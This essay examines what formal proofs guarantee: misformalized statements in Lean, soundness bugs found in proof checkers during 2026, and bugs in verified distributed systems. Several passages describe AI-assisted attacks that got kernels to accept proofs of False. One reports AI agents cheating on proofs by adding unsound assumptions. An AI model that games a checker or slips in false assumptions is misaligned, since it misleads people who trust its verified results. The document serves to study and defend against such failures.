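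A published list of omissions helps readers see what a result does not cover. Cremers and colleagues list six assumptions in their model, such as that a single thread never runs two kinds of handshake at once. They say they neither proved nor disproved that clients can reinstall group keys. They also exclude side channels and errors in particular products, so readers could tell that the Kr00k flaw, which was in the chips, didn't refute the proof. But authors can list only the omissions they have noticed, and readers may not see which ones matter. An equally careful list for the 2005 proof might have mentioned that it did not model encryption, and most readers would have found that unremarkable.

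The choice of which properties to verify reflects somebody's preferences, but stating it precisely lets others dispute it. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whether the tool was fair. Because each had used a definite measure instead of just calling the tool fair or unfair, Chouldechova could prove that the two measures conflict and show what is lost by choosing either one.

This reply works best where the statement is exact. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's biology judgment on Mythos 5.2 but rejects its decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. He cites an estimate by METR, an outside evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. In the card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research as the model coming close to substituting for the company's own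 researchers or causing "dramatic" acceleration. Because this threshold doesn't include a number, no measurement can settle whether 1.9 is dramatic.

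## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Once people have chosen a property, somebody has to write it in a formal language. As De Millo and colleagues pointed out, no proof covers this step. A formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant is a misformalization.

In January 2012 Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any proof assistant gave stronger guarantees of soundness than Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, replied that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". This is one expert's experience, from a time when most users were academics with no reason to cheat. Mark Adams objected in the same discussion that commercial pressure would eventually tempt contractors to exploit soundness bugs.

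### A theorem with one line to read

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a complete proof in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, excluding Mathlib, the community library it builds on. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. The agents wrote the other statements or adapted them from two earlier projects, checked one another's work and proved everything.

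Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to believe the theorem. A definition inside a proof works like an abbreviation. Replacing "modular curve" with its definition everywhere would leave the theorem's statement unchanged, because the statement doesn't contain the term. If an agent had defined modular curves wrongly, a later step might have failed, and the kernel would have rejected it. If every step had still passed, the proof would still have proved Fermat's theorem, but by a slightly different route from the textbooks.

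False lemmas are harmless for a similar reason. On the last day, one agent argued a case instead of computing it, and so approved a lemma that was false as written. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. Otherwise, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, and a sound checker would have rejected every attempt.

A reader has to read the goal and the definition of everything it mentions: natural numbers, addition, powers, equality and "greater than". These definitions come from Lean and Mathlib. Many other proofs rely on them, so somebody would probably have noticed a wrong definition of addition by now. But one of the new files could give "+" another meaning before the goal appears. To rule this out, Anthropic ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the proved statement exactly matches the one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib.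 The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from the one Anthropic's team wrote. Two kernels accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reviewed the proof and told Anthropic that it makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

Readers can trust only the final theorem after so little reading. The proof includes results named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but in restricted versions just strong enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The project's documentation warns that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Anyone who wants to use one of these results elsewhere needs to read its definitions first.

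### How the same line could go wrong

The goal is to prove that, for natural numbers a, b, c and n, if a, b and c are greater than 0 and n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0. Small changes to this statement differ greatly in their effects.

| Change | Effect in Lean |
|---|---|
| Drop "a > 0" | False, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³ |
| Drop "c > 0" | None, since aⁿ + bⁿ is never 0 when a and b are positive |
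| Write "n ≥ 2" for "n > 2" | False, since 3² + 4² = 5² |
| Add "n < 3" | Empty: no whole number lies between 2 and 3 |
| Write the conclusion as aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ ≠ 0 | False, since Lean computes 1³ + 1³ − 2³ as 0 |
| Add "a < c and b < c" and write the conclusion as (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ ≠ 1 | True, but trivial |

A false statement does the least harm, since nobody can prove it and a search for counterexamples will often expose it. A statement whose hypotheses nothing can satisfy is more dangerous, because it is easy to prove whatever its conclusion, and the kernel will accept the proof. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem that p is odd if p is prime and p = 4. The contradiction is obvious there, but in a longer statement a reader may only find it by combining several definitions.

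The subtraction and the fractions go wrong because Lean's functions return a value for every input, so Lean's developers had to pick values where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero gives 0, and division of natural numbers rounds down. In the version with fractions, Lean rounds both down to 0, so the theorem reduces to 0 ≠ 1 and has a very short proof. Nothing in the statement looks wrong, and a mathematician would read it as Fermat's equation divided by cⁿ, plus a condition that any solution meets anyway.

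Division by zero can also change what a statement means. The claim that 1/x is never 0 is true wherever 1/x is defined, but it is false in Lean, which sets 1/0 to 0. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project that had a similar problem with logarithms. The square root of x equals exp(½ log x) for positive x, but Lean sets log 0 to 0, so at x = 0 the formula gives 1 instead of 0. The project's own evaluator returned "no value" whenever a logarithm received a number that wasn't positive, and it treated the square root of 0 as a separate case.

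### Statements that rest on many definitions

Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state. The classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof in October 2026, is harder to state. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two combine into another and each can be undone. Simple groups are those that don't break down into smaller factors. The theorem states that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of 16 families "of Lie type", or one of 26 sporadic groups.

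That makes 44 entries, and a reader has to know what each one means in Lean. Some of the definitions are very hard to check by eye. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an early Lean version of the statement and defines several sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. One wrong exponent can produce a different group, or even a group with a single element. Writing out the elements instead isn't practical, since the largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 of them.

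If a definition is too narrow and leaves out a real simple group, the classification becomes false and a sound checker won't accept a proof. The theorem can remain true and provable with a definition that is too broad, but it will be weaker. In the extreme case, one family could be defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group, making the theorem trivial. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record while formalizing the proof, but Lean would not have flagged an overly broad family.

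One can test such definitions by proving known facts about them. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, does this for eight of the infinite families and 15 sporadic groups, not including the Monster. He proves how many elements each group has and that it is simple. Some orthogonal and symplectic groups have the same number of elements, so he tells them apart by counting classes of elements of order two. These proofs are about his own definitions, and they could support Axiom's theorem only if somebody proved that Axiom's definitions agree with his.

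### How often people get it wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people read and write linear temporal logic, a small language for specifying how software and robots behave over time. The language adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The idea came from a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed.

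First, 90 students wrote and answered questions, and the team used their mistakes to find likely misunderstandings. The team then gave selected questions to three other groups.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

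When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Suppose a door must stay locked for good once an alarm has sounded. The right formula is always(alarm ⇒ always(locked)). The formula always(alarm ⇒ locked) allows the door to unlock as soon as the alarm stops. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually.

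These error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work, because the team chose questions that had caused many misunderstandings in the first round and asked students to check only their syntax. A tool that tests a formula's meaning might have caught some errors. Each researcher answered just two of the writing questions. Still, people in every group made fewer mistakes when reading than when writing, so a second person who reads a specification should catch some of the first person's errors. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, so a second reader will miss some errors too.

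Mathematicians make such mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in *miniF2F*, a widely used set of competition and school problems for testing AI provers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a much larger collection, mostly of research problems, in which maintainers had fixed 291 misformalizations. In at least 83% of these, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, so a better source text would not have prevented the error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions a typical slip, in which someone formalizing a problem by Paul Erdős wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

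Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that by October 2026 the collection held 3,604 formalized statements and had received 511 such fixes. That is about one fix for every seven statements, not counting errors that nobody has found.

Browning and colleagues took more care with their own dataset. They spent ten months writing out the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, and reviewed each statement in depth. Then they ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors, test special cases and try to find a suspiciously simple proof or disproof.

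The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, all of which had passed the human review. In another seven cases the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails at ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. The error rate may be higher for harder material, since 36 of the 50 statements needed only definitions that Mathlib already had.

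### Specifications written by AI

Evidence on AI-written specifications is harder to interpret, because the models in published studies are often well behind the best current ones. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of 650 attempts passed an automatic check called model checking. The other three methods scored zero because of problems such as missing modules and conflicting directories, so their scores are little evidence of whether the models understood the systems. Passing the check also doesn't mean that a specification matches what its author wanted.

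*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for 303 C functions. The specifications generally preserved the functions' intended behavior but had only modest success in the verifier, with recurring errors about how programs use memory. Such errors take time to fix, but the verifier does report them.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines a more worrying failure by giving models a requirement in English and a program that might not meet it. When the program was wrong, a model might write a specification that was too weak, copy the program's mistake, or otherwise fail to expose the mismatch. Advanced prompting did not fully solve this. HoarePrompt, a method that uses no formal specifications, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement. A program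 will pass if the specification repeats its bug, so it seems safer to write the specification from the requirement alone, before seeing any code.

### What each check catches

Reading the theorem and every definition it depends on, as Adams's auditor does, can expose any kind of misformalization, but the *Annals* audits show how much careful readers miss. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares reviewers on formal versions of 227 textbook statements. A two-stage review, with Claude Opus 5.5 running the first stage, missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority of human reviewers had also accepted at least three unfaithful statements.

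Testing a statement on known cases doesn't depend as much on the reader's attention. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts that show whether a definition behaves as expected. Cases where the answer should be no are especially useful. For example, Fermat's equation has solutions for n = 2, so a version of the theorem for n = 2 should be false. The version with fractions can still be proved for n = 2, which exposes the rounding.

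Google's AlphaProof, an AI prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When its maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. This method is good at finding statements that are false, empty or too easy, but it is less likely to find one that is slightly weaker than intended and still hard to prove.

One way to test a program's specification is to introduce a bug deliberately and check whether the program still satisfies the specification. Suppose a sorting program is changed so that it drops the last number. If the specification still accepts its output, the specification is too weak. The specification for the duplicate-removal task in *A benchmark for vericoding* would have failed this test, since it accepted an empty list. The test won't reveal a specification that is too strong, but running a correct program against the specification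 will, because the program will fail. The test also can't show that a specification misses a kind of bug that nobody thought to introduce.

The equivalent for a theorem is to remove a hypothesis and see whether the proof still works. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 mistakenly included an extra hypothesis. A proof by the AI system Aristotle did not use it, so the intended theorem still followed.

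Proving expected consequences, as Höhn does for his groups, catches definitions that are too weak to imply them. It misses definitions that contradict themselves, because every expected consequence follows from those too. Whoever uses this check should also produce at least one object that satisfies the definition. Trying to produce one would have exposed both the even prime and the version of Fermat's theorem with "n < 3".

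Two people can also formalize the same text separately and then try to prove their statements equivalent. They are unlikely to make the same slip, such as typing m for n, but they may share a misunderstanding. If they had both worked from one of the seven *Annals* papers with a missing assumption, they would probably both have left it out. Some papers also rely on conventions that only specialists know. Browning and colleagues found that the meaning of "Fourier transform" can depend on context, and sometimes had to ask a paper's authors what they had meant.

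Translating the formal statement back into plain language lets someone who can't read Lean compare it with the original. This works well for catching a missing condition or a wrong variable, but badly for problems caused by Lean's conventions, because a translator will probably turn (a/c)ⁿ into an ordinary fraction without mentioning that Lean rounds the quotient. Translators may also write what the author obviously meant, correcting a mistake without noticing it. This is less likely if they haven't seen the original text.

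Another risk is that someone who supplies both the proof and the formal statement will choose a statement that suits the proof. Fixing the statement in advance prevents this. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only things such as imports and notation. The statement could still have been wrong, but OpenAI had not tailored it to the proof.

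Sometimes these checks show that the original question was incomplete. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. Several attempts to state this in Lean showed that the question needed more conditions, including one that excludes polynomials whose degree is a power of two. The informal version now includes them.

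## Checking the proof checker

A formal statement can express exactly what its author meant and still be false if the program that accepted its proof is unsound. Few people had any reason to look for soundness bugs when Lawrence Paulson played them down in 2012. Looking for them now takes little effort with language models, which people used in 2026 to get several proof checkers to accept a proof of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows.

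### How a kernel confines trust

Lean borrows the idea of types from programming, where they prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. If f is such a function and a is a proof of p, then f(a) is a proof of q. To accept it, the kernel only has to confirm that f takes a proof of p and that a is a proof of p.

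People seldom write these objects by hand. A theorem usually comes about like this:

1. The user writes the statement and calls a tactic, which is a program that looks for proofs.
2. The tactic builds a proof object. The tactic may be long and badly written, and a language model may have chosen it.
3. Lean translates the statement and the object into the kernel's own language, which is very small. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes the core of it with six kinds of expression, such as variables, functions and "for all".
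4. The kernel works out the object's type from scratch and compares it with the statement. If they match, it accepts the theorem.

Nobody has to trust the tactic, because a bad proof object fails at the fourth step. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) mention a bug in the grind tactic, which could treat two ways of writing the same value as two different values. In one case this led to an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected.

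The kernel still has to do some real work, such as computing the sum before it accepts 1 + 1 = 2. *What is the kernel?*, a guide by the developer of another Lean checker, describes a more delicate job. When a user defines a new type, such as lists, the kernel checks the definition and generates the rule for proving statements about all lists by induction. A wrong rule would be as harmful as a false axiom, and some of the worst bugs of 2026 were in this part of the kernel.

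Lean also meets the de Bruijn criterion, since it can write finished proof objects to a file for a separate program to recheck. The best-known such program is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Its value depends on how independently he worked, because a programmer who copies the official kernel's code will copy its mistakes. Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, has this problem. Lean's manual says that he developed it independently, but the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, says on its page *Checker "lean4lean"* that it derives directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs. A shared bug can cause a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

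According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept the kernel but extended it for speed, with features such as arithmetic on large numbers and nested inductive types. These changes introduced some soundness bugs, and the old independent checkers stopped working. Carneiro names testing, independent rewriting and formal verification as the remedies. He expected the least from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of and so never tested.

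### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 Stérin reported that Claude Opus 4.6, with expert guidance, had found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It also found three in outside checkers for Lean but none in Lean's official kernel.

On 22 July the developers of Lean's official kernel fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reasonably play down the danger. An attacker could use the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had more direct ways to cheat.

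Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd eventually leads to 1. Kumar's invalid proof passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. A definition can use one type inside another, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For some definitions of this kind, the official kernel discarded one part without checking it. nanoda checked that part, but its older version failed to check a name in another kind of expression. The proof put such an expression, which nanoda wrongly accepted, in the part that the official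 kernel discarded.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. De Moura therefore concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

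That possibility affects how much assurance a second kernel gives. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same honest mistake. But someone trying to get a false proof accepted can combine a bug in one kernel with a different bug in the other, as the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn.

Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included five soundness fixes, among them those for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug, but it still had at least one other soundness bug. The kernel saves time by storing which expressions it has found equal, and it compares expressions quickly using hashes, which are short codes computed from them. Two different expressions can have the same hash. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a proof of False in which such a collision leads the kernel to generate a wrong induction rule. Versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0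 all accepted the proof. Kernels that generate the rule in their own way, such as nanoda, reject it.

The next version, 4.34.0, fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the kernel, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove False in two different ways.

Lean can also accept a false theorem when its kernel works as designed. A proof can run compiled code to do a long calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch that the security company Trail of Bits found when it used GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code. A function that extracts part of a text should, by its logical definition, return an empty text when asked for a single byte at an astronomically distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text.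 Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem, and Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. Because this kind of mismatch can occur, the trusted parts of the SymCrypt proofs include two compiled proof methods.

### Lean's instructions for checking a proof

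The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

This is a precaution. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But Ho and colleagues saw agents cheat in cruder ways, such as adding an unsound assumption. A person can't find every such trick by reading millions of lines, so it makes sense to use a check that works whatever the author's intentions.

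The manual describes an escalating series of checks. The last row of this table is the version it recommends for possibly malicious proofs.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given everything in the imported files. | An imported file may contain an unfinished proof or a false axiom. |
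| List of axioms | The theorem depends only on the assumptions listed. | Code in the project may have added a theorem without sending it through the kernel. |
| Rechecking with lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel goes through them again. | A cunning author may have damaged the stored files, changed how Lean reads the statement or attacked the computer. |
| Comparator with the official kernel | The theorem matches a trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel out of reach of the author's code. | The official kernel may have a bug. |
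| Comparator with several kernels | Each kernel accepts the same proof. | Bugs may let the proof through all of them. |

Reading the list of axioms a proof depends on takes seconds and catches many problems. An ordinary theorem in Lean may depend on three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is a version of the axiom of choice, and one concerns treating related objects as equal. If somebody has used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the list includes another axiom. The list for the Trail of Bits proof also includes an extra axiom, which Lean adds for the compiled calculation.

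Tactics are programs, and they can tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on algebra in Lean, explains that rechecking everything by replaying it through the kernel from scratch restores trust in such cases. The developers recommend rechecking mainly for catching bugs and deterring simple attacks.

Comparator checks a proof against a theorem statement that the proof's author did not control. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file containing the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. The author then submits a solution file, which Comparator builds in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the file's code away from the rest of the computer. Comparator exports the finished proof, checks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the statement and every definition it uses match those in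 the challenge.

Hulin's bug did not affect this procedure. The Collatz proof and the hash collision would both have passed comparator with only the official kernel, so catching them required a second, up-to-date kernel. The manual therefore tells users to run comparator with several kernels whenever a proof may be malicious.

Even after the strictest check, the manual lists what a user is still assuming:

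- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator does its own job correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the kernels at once.
- The challenge file states the theorem correctly and doesn't mislead its readers.
- Whoever ran comparator met its requirements.

The fifth assumption raises all the problems of misformalization again. Of the others, the first concerns mathematics, the last depends on a person following instructions, and the rest concern software.

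People often don't check proofs this thoroughly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean mathematics, pointed out in November that nobody had yet run the necessary tests on them systematically. Three of the papers have been retracted, all without Lean code, but this is only weak evidence in favour of the papers with code, because the same sign error led to all three retractions. The Lean code that comes with a paper also doesn't necessarily prove its main theorem.

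### Kernels with proofs of their own

Since a kernel is a program, people can also try to verify it. Carneiro designed lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, to be verified. He also described Lean's logic in Lean and set out to prove that the checker implements it correctly. By August 2026 the proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, and lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel. De Moura thinks that anyone trying to complete the proof would have found the bug. That seems likely, since the proof would have had to justify accepting something that the program never checked.

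Carneiro had earlier given a paper proof that an expression in Lean has essentially only one type. While formalizing the theory, he found an error in a technical lemma, so in 2024 he listed the result as a conjecture again. His argument that Lean is consistent still holds because it can be made without the faulty lemma.

Breitner started a more ambitious attempt in the summer of 2026. He closely supervised Claude models as they wrote a new kernel in Lean, called con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The model interprets each type as a set and each object as a member of its type's set. It interprets the statement False as the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

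This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, such as forgetting to check part of a definition. It doesn't slow the checker down either. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The theorem is about con-leche's Lean source code, but the running program also depends on Lean's compiler and its routines for large numbers. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, the translation tool that Ho and colleagues also relied on, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust to let the same false proof through both kernels, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

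Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, is built on CakeML, a verified compiler, and its soundness proof covers the machine code that runs. The proof was done in another assistant, HOL4, so a sceptic would next question HOL4's kernel.

A sceptic of con-leche would question the official Lean kernel, which checked the consistency proof and had several soundness bugs that same summer. McCarthy's answer to this regress still holds for accidental bugs, and other kernels can recheck the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena's test files include an export of con-leche itself, apparently with its proof. Both nanoda and con-leche accept this export.

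The consistency theorem is also a formal statement that somebody had to write, so it could be weaker than its readers think. Testing is a useful second defence. In late November 2026 the Arena tested checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 and declined to process the other three, which is a limitation but not a soundness error. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

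### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

The consistency proof for con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the model is itself consistent. More work could change this kind of assumption but never eliminate it, because a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

The argument goes roughly as follows. For such a system T, Gödel constructed a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also prove by calculation that it had done so. That contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G. This reasoning is simple enough for T to carry out, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

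Lean's logic contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply. If someone proved in Lean, without further assumptions, that Lean's logic is consistent, they would have shown that it is inconsistent. The theorem about con-leche avoids this because it assumes that the set theory is consistent.

Logicians know quite precisely how much one has to assume to trust Lean's logic. Mathematicians usually work from a list of axioms called ZFC. As Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent together with the claim that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building bigger sets. Bresolin and Mamino also show that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove the same statements among those that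 are only about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. For such statements, someone who already trusts the extended set theory takes no additional risk by trusting Lean's logic.

Many theorems need only part of that trust. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that consistency is enough for a theorem stating that every whole number passes a test a computer can carry out. Fermat's Last Theorem can take this form, with one number encoding a, b, c and n. If it were false, there would be a counterexample, which Lean's logic could confirm by arithmetic. If the logic also proved the theorem, it would be inconsistent. A proof of Fermat's theorem in a consistent logic therefore shows that the theorem is true, even if the logic proves false statements of a more complicated kind.

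This limit probably matters much less in practice than the bugs do. De Moura says the Collatz bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's theory, and the hash collision and string function bugs were programming mistakes too. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, whereas the official kernel needed repeated repairs within a few weeks.

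### Smaller kernels or more of them

Paulson drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that kernels like Lean's contain too much. Robin Milner had shown half a century earlier how to protect a kernel without storing proofs. In his design, theorems have their own type in the programming language, and only the kernel's few rules of inference can create values of that type. In systems built this way, such as Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel constructs lists and trees from simpler sets and proves their induction rules. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail. Lean's kernel handles such definitions directly, so a mistake there can make it accept a false theorem.

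He also doubts that stored proofs are worth the memory they take up. The argument for storing them is that an independent program can check them, but he knew of no case where such a program had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

The Collatz bug and the hash collision give Paulson some support, because both involved inductive definitions, which a smaller kernel would have left to outside code. Breitner says Lean's developers have changed its logic to make checkers easier to write, which is a small move in Paulson's direction. But small kernels fail too. Adams got HOL Light to accept a falsehood by renaming a constant, and Paulson himself mentions soundness bugs found in Isabelle.

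His doubt about independent checkers looks weaker now, because the hash collision became known after he wrote. Somebody may have found that bug by other means, but anyone who had also run nanoda would have seen the false proof fail. Rechecking has also become fast. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

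De Moura's answer is to give users several kernels and make it easy to run them all. Lean now comes with four besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command rechecks a project with all of them. Outside developers have also written checkers. Breitner counted five checkers in the Arena in February 2026, and by December there were 36.

These numbers overstate the protection because many of the checkers are related. Some are versions of one another in different programming languages, and lean4lean follows the official code. Con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm and a consistency theorem, so running both protects against a fault in one compiler but not against an error in that theorem. Con-leche and nanoda would be a better pair, because con-leche has a proof and nanoda has a different author who worked from separate code.

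## Checking that the proof applies to the running system

A program can fail when run even if a sound kernel has accepted a proof of exactly the statement its author meant, because the theorem is about a model. A translation tool, a compiler, libraries, an operating system and a processor come between the model and the running program. Published lists of assumptions include these parts but give little idea of which ones fail in practice. Several teams have tried to find out by attacking verified software.

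### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes keep copies of the same data on several servers. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to program, and each prototype has a machine-checked proof that its code follows its protocol. The team read the code, duplicated and reordered network packets, and simulated disk writes that stopped halfway.

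The team found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. None was in the protocols, although the team had specifically looked for bugs there.

Most of the shim bugs came from a false assumption about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when it received only part of one. It also overwrote its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data.

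One crash occurred in code generated from a verified function. The function listed the log entries that a lagging server had missed, calling itself for each entry. With more than 500,000 entries, it used up the memory set aside for such calls. The proof did not cover this because a function in a proof assistant's logic never runs out of memory.

The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which read only the first message in the verifier's output. If the underlying prover crashed, the second message reported the crash, but the build program missed it and marked the code as verified. IronFleet's developers had shipped the prover with incompatible libraries that made it crash, so even a program that asserted "false" could pass. No logical rule was at fault, and a smaller kernel would not have prevented the bug.

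One of the specification bugs is open to dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off IronFleet's protection against carrying out a repeated request twice, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this, but a user who expected the protection would still have been misled.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the verified systems had no protocol bugs, which is what one would expect if the proofs work. A verified component can violate its proved property only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification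 or the verifier. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no shim bugs.

The study can't show that the rest of the trusted computing base is safer than the shim layer, because the team did not search the operating systems, the hardware or the verifiers' cores for bugs. It does suggest starting tests with the code at the edge of the proof, which was typically only a few hundred lines long. A set of tests aimed at that code detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

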